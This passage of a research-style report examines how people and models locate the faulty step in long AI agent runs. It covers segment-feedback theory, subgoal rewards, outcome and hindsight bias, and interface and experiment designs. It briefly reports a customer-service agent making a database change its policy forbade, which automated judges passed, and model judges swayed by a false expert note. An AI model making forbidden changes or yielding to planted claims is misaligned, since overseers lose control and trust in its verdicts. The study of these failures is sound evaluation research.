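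where R₁ and R₂ are the sums of the estimated rewards for the steps in each clip. The formula treats every step in a clip alike, wherever it comes. A single comparison doesn't show which step mattered, but the model can learn this from many comparisons of clips that contain different steps.

Adding up the steps may be reasonable for a two-second clip of a robot walking, but it is a worse description of how people judge long experiences, since they give extra weight to peaks and endings. A clip may also leave out the cause of what it shows. If an evaluator compares steps 36 to 40 of the failed sales run with the same steps of a successful one, they see the email and the complaint but not the misread column, so their preference can only give the reward model information about the last five steps. Longer clips include more causes, though Christiano and colleagues found that they gave less information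 per frame.

In other systems, people judge each step until something goes wrong. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), Lightman and colleagues had people label the steps of a language model's solutions to math problems, stopping at the first mistake. A solution's score was the product of the estimated probabilities that each step was correct. Picking the highest-scoring of many solutions gave the right answer on 78% of the test problems, compared with 72% when the scores came from a reward model trained only on final answers.

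Stopping at the first mistake makes sense for a mathematical argument because one false step makes it invalid. But an agent may soon repair its first mistake, such as the mistyped file name at step 3. The training data then include that harmless slip but omit the misread column and the dismissed warning. Having the annotator mark the earliest decisive error instead would solve only part of the problem, since a label at step 6 still leaves out the warning at step 14.

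An algorithm that learns from verdicts on whole runs has to divide the credit among the actions itself. If it gives every action the same share, it needs many runs to learn that correct calculations also appear in successful runs, and it may need far more to identify rare mistakes. Judging parts of a run could reduce the number of runs needed.

### How many cuts, and where

*Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback* (Du, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) analyzes how much dividing a run into segments before judging it helps learning. In the paper's model, a run has H steps, each with a hidden reward between −r and r, and is divided into m segments of equal length. Each segment receives one judgment. The paper measures learning by regret, the total reward an agent loses over many runs because it doesn't yet follow the best policy (rule for choosing actions).

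The effect of extra cuts depends on the kind of feedback. With summed feedback, the learner receives each segment's total reward plus random noise. Extra segments hardly help, because the learner gets more totals but each carries less information about the whole run. Du and colleagues proved that these two effects nearly cancel, so the lowest achievable regret varies with the number of segments, m, by at most a logarithmic factor.

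With yes-or-no feedback, the learner sees a thumbs up with probability 1/(1 + e^(−R)), where R is the segment's total reward, and a thumbs down otherwise. Regret then grows with the factor exp(Hr/2m), and Du and colleagues proved that no algorithm can avoid a factor of nearly this size. Long segments cause this problem because their total rewards can be so large that the answer is almost always the same.

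The table shows this for a 40-step run in which good steps are worth 0.5 and bad steps −0.5.

| Segments | Thumbs up if all steps in a segment are good | Thumbs up if one step is bad | Factor in the regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | 22,026 |
| 4 | 99.3% | 98.2% | 12.2 |
| 8 | 92.4% | 81.8% | 3.5 |
| 40 | 62.2% | 37.8% | 1.3 |

One bad step doesn't visibly change the verdict on the whole run, but it lowers the approval rate of a five-step segment by more than ten points. Most of the benefit of splitting a run comes from the first few cuts. Regret also depends on other factors, some of which grow with the number of segments, so the last column doesn't show the total reduction in regret. In Du and colleagues' simulations, regret fell steeply with more segments under yes-or-no feedback but barely changed under summed feedback.

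Human evaluators probably don't follow either model closely. A client will reject a table with wrong totals however many good steps went into it, so a single mistake can turn a verdict from yes to no. Dividing the run would still help in that case, simply because it leaves fewer steps to check. After a thumbs down for a whole forty-step run, any of the forty steps could be the cause. A thumbs down for one of eight equal segments narrows that to five, provided the evaluator rejects the segment that contains the cause.

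In October 2026, Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation* (2026), extended the theory to much larger sets of situations and found the same contrast between the two kinds of feedback. They also examined segments of different lengths, though only for yes-or-no feedback and for a learner that already knows how its actions affect the environment. A segment of length ℓ then adds

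e^(ℓr) + 2 + e^(−ℓr)

to a sum whose square root appears in the limit they proved on regret. Because this cost grows exponentially with length, one long segment can outweigh all the others.

The sales run shows how large the effect can be. Its four phases last 10, 10, 16 and 4 steps. With r = 0.5, their contributions to the limit total about 3,293 before the square root is taken, and the 16-step computing phase accounts for about nine tenths of that. Four ten-step segments would total 602. The square root is therefore about 2.3 times higher for the natural phases than for the equal segments. Splitting the computing phase in half would reduce the total to 424.

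In Liu and colleagues' analysis, equal lengths are best for a given number of segments, but they leave open whether a better algorithm could benefit from unequal ones. They assume that people judge every segment equally well, wherever the cuts fall. But people link information within an event more strongly than across a boundary, so a segment that starts halfway through a calculation could be harder to judge. If so, it may be best to keep the natural boundaries and add cuts only within long phases, but nobody seems to have tested both approaches with human evaluators.

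### Rewards for subgoals

Some developers of language-model agents already divide runs by meaning. *HISR* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to group an agent's turns by the subgoal they serve. A reward model then scores each segment, and is trained so that the scores add up to the run's final result. On ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, more than half of the segments contained at least two turns. In failed runs, GPT-4o often put several attempts at the same subgoal into one segment, as a human reader might.

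The reward model gave late segments 66.3% of the reward. Lu and colleagues suggest this is because late segments are closer to the end of the task. In one run, the agent had to clean a bowl and put it in the fridge. Finding the bowl earned 0.118, cleaning it earned 0.132, and putting it in the fridge earned 0.681. So credit can be concentrated near the end of a run even when no human evaluator chooses a step.

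To correct this, Lu and colleagues compare two estimates of how likely each action was. One uses only what came before the action, and the other also uses what came after. If the action looks more likely in hindsight, its segment gets more weight. In the bowl example, this raised the reward for finding the bowl to 0.205 and lowered the reward for returning it to 0.589. Hindsight is useful here because the method measures how well each action fits the rest of the run, not whether the agent should have foreseen the result.

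| Training method | ALFWorld | VirtualHome |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of successful runs | 73.1 | 51.8 |
| PPO, with a reward only for the final result | 73.9 | 51.0 |
| Best earlier method with rewards for each turn | 79.1 | 53.4 |
| HISR without the hindsight correction | 80.6 | 55.1 |
| HISR without subgoal segments | 82.1 | 57.9 |
| Full HISR | 83.6 | 59.1 |

The figures are scores out of 100, and VirtualHome is another set of household tasks. Adding PPO, a standard training algorithm, to imitation barely raised scores when the only reward was for the final result. The full method did clearly better than the best earlier one, but dividing runs into subgoals contributed only 1.5 points on ALFWorld and 1.2 on VirtualHome. ALFWorld's percentages imply a test of 134 tasks, so 1.5 points is two more successes. The hindsight correction contributed more, adding 3.0 points on ALFWorld and 4.0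 on VirtualHome.

HISR also raised the best score on WebShop, a set of online shopping tasks, from 64.1 to 69.1, but it did so without using subgoal segments. GPT-4o had judged that 89.3% of those runs needed no grouping, so Lu and colleagues rewarded each turn separately. Subgoals are a promising unit for some tasks, but none of these results shows that human evaluators would judge them more accurately than single turns.

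### Complaints at the end of an interaction

Real users seldom judge each part of a run. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) write in *A Rubric-Supervised Critic from Sparse Real-World Outcomes* that users of coding agents rarely give direct feedback, and usually do so at the end of the interaction rather than when the trouble began. They offer this as a reason for their method, not as a measured result, but it is consistent with users often seeing only the finished work.

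The method starts a new segment with each user request and ends it when the agent reports that it has finished, so the whole sales run up to the email could be one segment. If the client then asks for a chart and notices the wrong totals only when they see it, the complaint comes after the chart segment. A system that assigns complaints to the latest segment will assign this one to the chart, although the mistake was made in the table.

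One of their solutions is to score each segment by its code survival, the share of its added or changed lines that remain in the final version. If 80 of 100 lines remain, the score is 0.8. This is more precise than crediting every segment when a project accepts the work, but it only identifies where the discarded code was written, which may not be where the mistake began. An agent may write good code for a bad plan it made earlier, and the user may delete all of that code.

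Code survival was available for only 4% of the 151,837 segments in their data. To make use of the others, they had a language model label each segment with up to 24 features, such as misunderstood instructions, too little testing or a user's request to undo something. Two features mark failures of the platform or network, so a developer can separate these from failures of the agent. The labels describe what went wrong in a segment, but not at which step.

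Wang, Chen and colleagues then trained a critic, a model that predicts both the features and whether a segment will succeed. On the SWE-bench coding tasks where the choice could matter, using the critic to choose among eight attempts raised the success rate by 15.9 points over choosing at random. Critics trained only on benchmark runs did no better than chance at predicting outcomes in real use. Judgments of whole segments can therefore help choose between attempts, even if they don't show which action to change.

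### When step 38 takes the blame for step 6

Suppose the sales agent handles 100 requests. The figures are already in euros in 80 of them, but the other 20 have figures in dollars, which the agent misreads. It sends a table every time, so 20 clients receive a wrong one. An evaluator labels a step in each of the 20 failed runs, and the developer trains the agent to avoid the labelled action.

If the evaluator blames step 38, the agent learns to send fewer tables. If training halves how often it sends one, and the agent can't tell a wrong table from a right one at that step, it will hold back half of each kind. If the evaluator instead blames step 6, the corresponding assumption is that training halves the number of misread columns.

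| Training | Correct tables sent | Wrong tables sent | Tables not sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80 | 20 | 0 |
| Blame on step 38 | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Blame on step 6 | 90 | 10 | 0 |

A developer who counts only wrong tables will see the same improvement either way. But blaming step 38 has left half the clients without a table, and the agent still misreads every dollar column. A reward model could make this worse by giving low scores to invoices, reports and anything else the agent sends to a client.

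Blaming step 38 would do less harm if the agent could learn from it to check for dollar figures just before sending. This check is possible because the log still contains the original column heading. But a label that identifies only the step doesn't specify what to check, and training may instead make the agent reluctant to send anything.

Adding the successful runs to the training data would also reduce the harm. If sending gets +1 in each of the 80 successful runs and −1 in each of the 20 failures, its average is 0.6, and the agent will probably continue to send tables. Datasets that contain only failures lack this protection. Even with the successful runs included, the agent will continue to misread dollar columns, because no label corrects that error.

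Collecting more labels helps if evaluators make unrelated mistakes. Suppose three people label each of the 20 failures. If 30 of their 60 labels fall on step 6 and the rest fall on 30 different steps, step 6 stands out clearly. But if 40 of the 60 labels fall on step 38 because evaluators share a preference for late steps, doubling the number of evaluators will probably produce about 80 such labels out of 120, and the reward model will become more confident in the wrong answer.

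Even an evaluator who correctly identifies step 6 as the fault may not give the agent enough information. The agent always misreads dollar columns, so another misreading is no worse than its usual behaviour and has an advantage of zero under the definition MacGlashan and colleagues use. If the agent checked the currency, that step would have a positive advantage and the evaluator could praise it, but there may be no run in which this happens. The developer may have to write an example in which the agent reads the column heading and converts the figures.

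## Designing interfaces for judging agent runs

An interface for judging runs controls how much of the log evaluators see at once, when they learn the outcome, and which questions they answer. Changing any of these might correct a biased label before it reaches a developer or a reward model. Developers have built tools that divide runs into parts or restart them from an earlier step, but user studies of these tools have mostly measured how well people understand a run, not whether they find the faulty step.

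### Marking event boundaries

An evaluator who loses track of a long log may rely on the last steps. Dividing the log into events could help them remember the earlier ones. The interface can mark the event boundaries or have the evaluator mark them.

Flores, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *Event Segmentation Improves Event Memory up to One Month Later*, ran five online experiments in which people marked event boundaries themselves. Participants watched films of everyday activities, such as making breakfast, that lasted about four to six minutes, knowing that a memory test would follow. One group pressed a key at each boundary, and another just tried to remember the film. In two of the experiments, a third group pressed the key every 15 seconds, to test whether pressing a key was enough to affect memory. Afterwards, participants described the film and picked out stills that came from it.

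The table shows, in standard deviations, how much better people remembered a film if they had marked boundaries than if they had only watched. Flores and colleagues don't report effect sizes in this form, so the figures are estimates from their test statistics and group sizes. Where a cell has several figures, they come from different experiments.

| Delay before the test | Advantage in recall | Advantage in recognising stills |
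|---|---|---|
| None | −0.1, −0.2 | −0.1, −0.2 |
| 10 minutes | 0.6, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.5, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 |
| 1 day | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| 1 week | 0.7 | 0.4 |
| 1 month | 0.2, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.3 |

Marking boundaries didn't help on an immediate test, but it usually helped a little or moderately after ten minutes or more. After a month, the benefit was reliable only for recognition, and only when Flores and colleagues combined two samples.

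The larger figures may be too high. They come from the first experiment, where the average recall scores suggest an advantage of only about 0.2, and it is unclear why the averages and the test statistics differ. Only 29% of the people who marked boundaries in that experiment remained in the analysis, compared with 62% of those who just watched, partly because Flores and colleagues excluded anyone without valid key presses. Excluding inattentive people from one group makes that group look better. The same rule applied to the people who pressed a key every 15 seconds, and 35% of them remained. People who marked boundaries also recalled more than this group, but that difference wasn't reliable in the last experiment. The recall score was a word count adjusted for the film. It had tracked hand-scored recall fairly closely in earlier data (r = 0.77), but it can't distinguish an accurate description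 from a long one.

An evaluator can reopen the log, so memory matters less to them than to someone who has watched a film once. Memory probably matters most when they decide what to reread. The ten-minute delay is realistic, since the experts who labelled Who&When spent about 27 minutes on each run.

The main drawback is the effort, which the evaluator might otherwise spend checking the agent's work. *Segmentation and Memory in Interactive, Inferential Events* (Karagoz, 2025) concludes that high demands on a person's control of their own thinking can reduce the benefits to memory, and judging a run makes such demands. Age may also matter. Smith, Hall and colleagues (2024) tested people aged 20 to 79, but the title of their paper, *Attention to Event Segmentation Improves Memory in Young Adults*, mentions an improvement only for the young.

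If an interface marks the event boundaries, people don't have to find them themselves. In *Effects of cues to event segmentation on subsequent memory*, Gold, Zacks and Flores (2017) edited films so that the picture slowed and paused at each boundary while a bell rang. Viewers then saw a slideshow of the cued moments. In two experiments, with 98 and 80 people, the cues raised recall of what happened at the boundaries from 27% to 37% (d = 0.58) and from 28% to 36% (d = 0.49). Recall of the whole film improved less, from 26% to 29% (d = 0.17) and from 25% to 29% (d = 0.29). Cues in the middle of events mostly gave results between those for boundary cues and no cues, so some of the benefit may come from pausing anywhere.

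The cues may therefore help an evaluator remember the wrong steps. In the sales run, the boundaries come after steps 10, 20 and 36, but the misread column at step 6 and the dismissed warning at step 14 are both in the middle of a phase. Cues at the boundaries would mainly help the evaluator remember how each phase ended.

Boundaries can also hide a fault that spans two phases. An evaluator who judges each phase separately sees that the agent opened every file while gathering data and explained away a small mismatch while checking it. The fault is obvious only when the two phases are considered together, and people already find it harder to connect information from different events. An interface could counter this by asking evaluators, at the end of each phase, what the agent will be assuming in the next phase, though this remedy is untested. After step 10 of the sales run, the answer would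 be that all the figures are in euros, which the evaluator could then check.

### Moving between phases and single steps

An evaluator who sees only four phases will miss the column heading. An evaluator who reads every log entry may lose sight of the plan and, if Newtson's findings on fine segmentation apply to logs, blame the model's character too readily. Letting evaluators switch between the two views could limit both problems.

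*From Watching to Steering* (Yan, Lei and colleagues, 2026) presents VibeTrace, a tool of this kind for coding agents. VibeTrace shows each subtask as a card with a flow chart of the agent's actions, and the evaluator can click an action to open the full record. AgentStepper, Hutter and Pradel's debugger, shows a one-sentence summary of each message and opens the full text in a separate window.

VibeTrace also colours failed actions red. One user who reviewed a run found three of them: a search tool had refused a request, a shell command was too long, and a tool call was invalid. The refused search did no harm. The other two errors both happened because the agent had no tool for writing files. The colour made the errors easy to find, but the user still had to work out which ones mattered. In the sales run, step 6 wouldn't be red, because the agent opened the spreadsheet successfully.

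A tool that lets evaluators move between levels also has to define the smallest unit they can label. In the annotation tool *Annotrace* (Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues, 2026), the unit is a step in a nested list, and the format of the log determines how small it is. The tool reads six formats. In one, a step is a whole message. In another, a worker agent's reasoning arrives as a single block of text, and Annotrace splits it into cycles that each contain a thought, an action and a response. If a step contains smaller steps, annotators label only the smaller ones by default, so nobody labels the same thing twice.

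The smaller unit can make a fault visible. In one run that Huang and colleagues show, a worker agent had to check whether a man was an actor. It reasoned that he was a software engineer and then answered "yes". The contradiction is within one cycle, but an annotator who could label only the worker's whole reply would have to mark all of it wrong. However, because the unit depends on the format, two tools may number the same run differently, and a label that is five steps late in one format could be one step late in another.

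Summaries make the coarse view possible, but they can leave out the decisive detail. To write its summaries, AgentStepper gives a language model each message along with the previous one and prompts it to focus on what changed. For step 6 of the sales run, a model might write "The agent opens the March sales file", which is accurate but leaves out that the figures are in dollars. A model that makes the same mistake as the agent could write that they are in euros.

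In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) found that an automated check rejected valid requests because it read a digest of the evidence instead of the whole log. The check had to approve changes proposed by a customer-service agent, but the digest left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity. The twelve professionals whom Yan and colleagues interviewed doubted summaries written by agents and preferred a record of what the agent had done. An interface should therefore keep the original text one click away, and evaluators should open it before they name the step at fault.

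### What the user studies measured

User studies of four tools offer some evidence on how people read runs. *Interactive Debugging and Steering of Multi-Agent AI Systems* (Epperson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) describes AGDebugger, which lets developers return a team of agents to an earlier message, edit that message and continue from there. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) describes a dashboard for supervising several agents at once.

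| Tool | People | What the study measured | Result without and with the tool | Accuracy in locating a faulty step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentStepper | 12 | Bugs found in the agent's program | 17%, 60% | Not measured |
| | | Comprehension of a run | 64%, 67% | |
| AGDebugger | 14 | How people diagnose errors and steer agents | No comparison | Not among the main findings |
| AgentGUI | 8 | Finding information in a run | 80%, 93% correct | Not measured |
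| VibeTrace | 20 | Comprehension, error location and root cause together | 76%, 95% correct | Only as part of the total score |

VibeTrace's study comes closest to measuring what an evaluator needs. Each participant answered ten multiple-choice questions, five with VibeTrace and five with the coding agent's ordinary log. They took an average of 44 seconds per question with VibeTrace and 100 seconds with the log. However, Yan and colleagues give no separate score for the questions about locating errors. Each question also covered only part of a session and came with a short list of answers, so nobody had to search a hundred steps for a fault.

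AgentGUI's study used a simpler task. Participants answered questions such as how the agent had spent its time and which files it had produced, and the quiz included directions on where to look in the interface. They were faster with AgentGUI (90 seconds per question, against 145 with the comparison tool) and more accurate, though one participant's score of 50% on the comparison tool accounts for some of the difference in accuracy.

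All these tools also combine several features. VibeTrace differs from an ordinary log in its cards, colours, links and layout, so its results can't show whether grouping steps into subtasks helped. To find out, researchers would have to change one feature at a time.

### Judging each part before the outcome is known

Telling evaluators to ignore the outcome probably won't prevent outcome bias or hindsight bias. An interface can instead reveal the log one phase at a time and record a judgment of each phase before it shows the next. Separate judgments may also keep a bad ending from dominating the overall rating, as they did in Ariely and Zauberman's experiments on annoying sounds.

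Hiding the outcome also takes away useful information. Shen and colleagues' reader, who didn't know the outcomes, found no mistake in some failed runs. GPT-5.4 matched the human labels on coding runs far less often when it didn't know which software tests had failed. Someone who knows the sales table has wrong totals can trace them back through the calculations instead of having to check everything.

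The interface could therefore collect two sets of judgments. Before learning the outcome, the evaluator rates how reasonable each phase was, and the interface saves those ratings. It then shows the outcome, and the evaluator identifies what caused it. The ratings would help an auditor decide whether the agent was careless, and the judgments about cause would help a developer fix the agent.

If an evaluator rates step 12 as reasonable and then blames it after learning the outcome, hindsight may explain the change, or the evaluator may have missed a real mistake the first time, just as the agent did. To tell which, someone has to check what information the agent had at step 12. The method also takes longer, because the evaluator has to reread at least part of the log.

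### Asking about four steps instead of one

If a form has room for only one step, evaluators have to decide what "the fault" means. Some will name the step where the error began and others the step that did the harm, and their labels will look like a disagreement about the run. The interface could have separate fields for the origin of the error, the missed chance to repair it, the irreversible act and the visible failure. In the sales run, these are steps 6, 14, 38 and 40.

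Im's study is a precedent for asking evaluators separate questions. Two annotators judged 120 customer-service episodes on whether the agent had completed the task correctly, whether it had followed the company's policy, and whether it had been right to change the database. The answers can differ within an episode. In one, the agent politely cancelled a reservation that the policy didn't allow it to cancel, and a language model that judged the conversation passed it.

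The annotators identified 11 episodes with a forbidden change. The main automated judge passed at least 10 of them, while a simple rule that needs no language model caught all 11. The rule checks whether the task called for a database change and whether the agent made one. An interface could use a similar rule to list every email, payment and deletion, so evaluators needn't search for irreversible acts. The list would not show which of them were mistakes. The sales task called for an email and the agent sent one, so Im's rule would pass step 38 even though the table was wrong.

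Four questions take longer to answer than one, and evaluators may feel they have to answer them all. A run may contain no warning that the agent could have heeded, so each question needs "none" as an option. The form should also let evaluators name a cause outside the log, such as an out-of-date contact list. Annotrace can shorten the form by showing some questions only after particular answers. For example, it could show the question about the kind of error only if the annotator has marked a step as wrong.

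### Several candidates, with confidence

Evaluators who agree on what "origin" means may still lack the evidence to tell which step it was. The experts who labelled Who&When had such doubts, but the dataset doesn't show them because it records only one step per run. An interface could record this uncertainty by letting evaluators divide 100 points among several steps.

Suppose Ana gives 60 points to step 6, 30 to step 14 and 10 to step 38, while Ben gives 30, 60 and 10. On a form that accepts only one step, Ana would pick step 6 and Ben step 14, so they would disagree completely. With points, they agree on 70 out of 100, the sum of the smaller number for each step (30 + 30 + 10). A developer would know to examine both steps 6 and 14, and a reward model could learn from both instead of treating one as certainly right.

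The points are useful only if they match how often evaluators are correct. If Ana gives 60 points to a step in each of 50 runs, about 30 of those steps should be the origin. Checking this requires runs in which the origin is known. Evaluators may also spread their points widely to avoid being wrong. Confidence won't reveal every mistake, since the students in Papenmeier and colleagues' study weren't especially unsure when they reported a kick they hadn't seen.

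### Rerunning from an edited step

To test whether an error was decisive, an evaluator normally has to imagine how the run would have gone if that step had been corrected. They could instead correct the step and let the agent continue. AGDebugger makes this possible by saving the agents' state before each message. VibeTrace lets the user start a new branch from any earlier action and shows it beside the original run.

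Epperson and colleagues list telling whether an edit had any effect as an open challenge in debugging agents. An agent may succeed on a second attempt even if nobody changes anything. Suppose this agent would read the column correctly and finish the task in 30% of unedited reruns from step 6. An evaluator who makes a useless edit there and reruns the agent once has a 30% chance of seeing it succeed. Ten reruns with the edit and ten without would be much more informative. If eight succeed with the edit and three without, the edit probably helped.

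The wording of the edit matters too. AGDebugger's users often made the instructions more detailed, gave the agents a simpler task or changed their plan. Such changes are useful for rescuing a run, but they make it hard to tell whether a particular step was at fault. If the evaluator adds "check all currencies and investigate any mismatch" at step 6, the agent may succeed because it now acts on the warning at step 14. A better test of step 6 would change only how the agent reads the column.

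Reruns can't settle every disagreement, because correcting either step 6 or step 14 would rescue the sales run. Evaluators may test only the step they already suspect and stop when the edited run succeeds. Reruns also cost money, and the test environment must intercept emails and payments so that no real client receives them. Shen and colleagues restarted their agent hundreds of times per run, far more than most developers could afford, so testing two or three candidate steps is more realistic.

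### Drafted labels can anchor the evaluator

Many teams have a language model draft the labels before a person sees the run. In Annotrace, the model can answer the same questions as the human annotator, taking three to five seconds for a whole run. Seeing these drafts first can cause anchoring, in which someone's judgment stays too close to the first answer they saw. An evaluator who reads that step 38 was at fault may look for reasons to agree.

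Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, measured a similar effect in automated judges. Four language models judged agent runs from five datasets, and could run code, query databases and inspect files to check the results. Each judged the runs with and without a note that a domain expert had already reviewed the run and reached the opposite verdict. The false note overturned up to 40% of the correct verdicts. In one case, a judge confirmed that all 200 rows of a database had moved as required, but still failed the run. Even a note whose writer admitted to only skimming the run overturned about one correct verdict in ten.

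This result concerns models' verdicts on whole runs, not people's choice of a step. It shows that a draft can influence a judge even when the judge has access to the evidence, but human evaluators could be more or less susceptible. The best evidence on people is Fan and colleagues' comparison of labels made with and without drafts, which suggests that the drafts did little harm in that study.

Different wording might reduce the effect. When Brown and colleagues varied the note for one of the models, telling it that the run contained a certain type of error influenced it far more than asking it to check for that error. An interface could therefore display "Check the currency at step 6" instead of "The fault is at step 6". Whether this would also work for people is a guess, and both versions still direct them to step 6.

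A safer interface shows the model's draft only after the evaluator has answered, and keeps both the original and the revised answer. Annotrace records whether a person or the model gave each answer, and never lets the model overwrite a person's. That helps researchers study anchoring afterwards but doesn't prevent it if the evaluator sees the draft first. Delaying the draft loses much of the time it would have saved. As a compromise, a team could withhold drafts for a random tenth of its runs and check whether people choose different steps without them.

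Agreement between models does not guarantee that their labels are correct. Two models that labelled six runs in Annotrace agreed on 91% of 22 answers (kappa 0.82), but they could have made the same mistakes.

### A labelling procedure for the sales run

The procedure below combines the design choices for a run that matters enough to justify the time.

1. The software groups the 40 steps into phases (1–10, 11–20, 21–36 and 37–40) and lists any actions that affected something outside the agent. The evaluator can move a boundary and can always open the original entries.
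2. The evaluator reads one phase at a time, without knowing the outcome. After each phase, they rate how reasonable the agent's decisions were, note any suspicious steps, and write down what the next phase takes for granted. The interface stops at step 39, before the complaint, and saves the answers.
3. The interface reveals the complaint. The evaluator traces the wrong totals back to their source, then names the origin, the missed repair, the irreversible act and the visible failure. They can divide their confidence among several steps, answer "none", or name a cause outside the log.
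4. The interface shows the model's draft and any labels from other evaluators. The evaluator may revise their answers, and the interface keeps both versions.
5. If the answer will affect training or an expensive repair, a developer reruns the agent from the leading candidates. Some reruns include the correction and others don't, and none can send a real email.

An evaluator who spots the dollar column might leave this record:

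| Question | Step and confidence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | Step 6 (80%), step 14 (20%) | The heading says dollars, but the agent treats the figures as euros |
| Missed repair | Step 14 (90%), none (10%) | The agent dismisses the mismatch without looking for its cause |
| Irreversible act | Step 38 (100%) | The email gives the client the wrong table |
| Visible failure | Step 40 (100%) | The client complains |

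The developer can use the error's origin to fix how the agent reads spreadsheets, and the missed repair to fix how it responds to warnings. The auditor can see that the email spread the error but that sending the email was part of the task. A training system could learn from steps 6 and 14 without discouraging the agent from sending tables.

The evaluator may still overlook the column heading. Writing "all figures are in euros" after step 10 gives them a reason to check the heading, but if they don't, the procedure works only if they trace the totals back at the third stage. The procedure will also take longer than filling in a single step number. For routine failures, the four questions alone might be worth the extra time.

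### An experiment to test it

Nobody has yet tested this combination, and doing so requires runs in which the faulty step is known. Researchers could return the agent to a chosen step in a successful run, resample its next action until it makes a plausible mistake, and then let it continue as usual. They would keep the runs that failed and confirm with reruns that correcting the chosen step usually restores success. The agent's own mistakes should stand out less than ones that a person writes into the log.

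Every participant would read the same steps, up to but not including the first visible failure. The experiment would vary two things:

- **Boundaries:** some logs have no marked boundaries, some have them between natural phases, and some have the same number in the middle of phases. Comparing the last two would show whether the location of a boundary matters or whether any pause helps.
- **Knowledge of the outcome:** half the participants learn before reading whether the run failed, and the others learn only after they have answered.

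This gives six groups. Every group would also read some successful runs, so that participants who don't know the outcome can't assume a failure. All participants would name the step most likely to contain a serious mistake, even if they thought the run had gone well. Otherwise, those who found no mistake would drop out of the comparison, and most of them would be people who didn't know the outcome.

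The main measure would be the signed distance from the true step:

d = marked step − true step.

If the fault is at step 6, a mark at step 14 scores +8 and a mark at step 3 scores −3. A positive average means evaluators place the fault too late. Since early and late errors can cancel out, researchers should also report the average absolute distance and the share of marks on exactly the right step.

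The position of the fault also affects the score. Someone who picks steps at random from a 40-step run will choose step 20.5 on average. If the fault is at step 6, their average distance from it is +14.5, which looks like a strong bias towards late steps even though they are only guessing. If the fault is at step 35, the average is −14.5. The experiment therefore needs as many late faults as early ones. It should also place some faults beside a phase boundary and others in the middle of a phase, because boundary cues may lead evaluators to mark steps near the boundary.

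The experiment would have to be larger than the studies of existing tools. Suppose signed distances have a standard deviation of ten steps and the researchers want to detect a difference of three steps between people who know the outcome and people who don't. With the usual 5% significance level and 80% chance of detecting the difference, they would need about 174 labels per group. If each person labels 12 runs, each group needs at least 15 people, and more in practice because one person's labels tend to resemble one another. At 27 minutes per run, each participant would work for more than five hours.

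A seventh group could follow the first three stages of the full procedure, and its answer for the origin would count as the marked step. Researchers should compare its results separately for early and late faults, because an interface that merely pushes people towards earlier steps would look successful when the fault is at step 6 but make their answers worse when it is at step 35.
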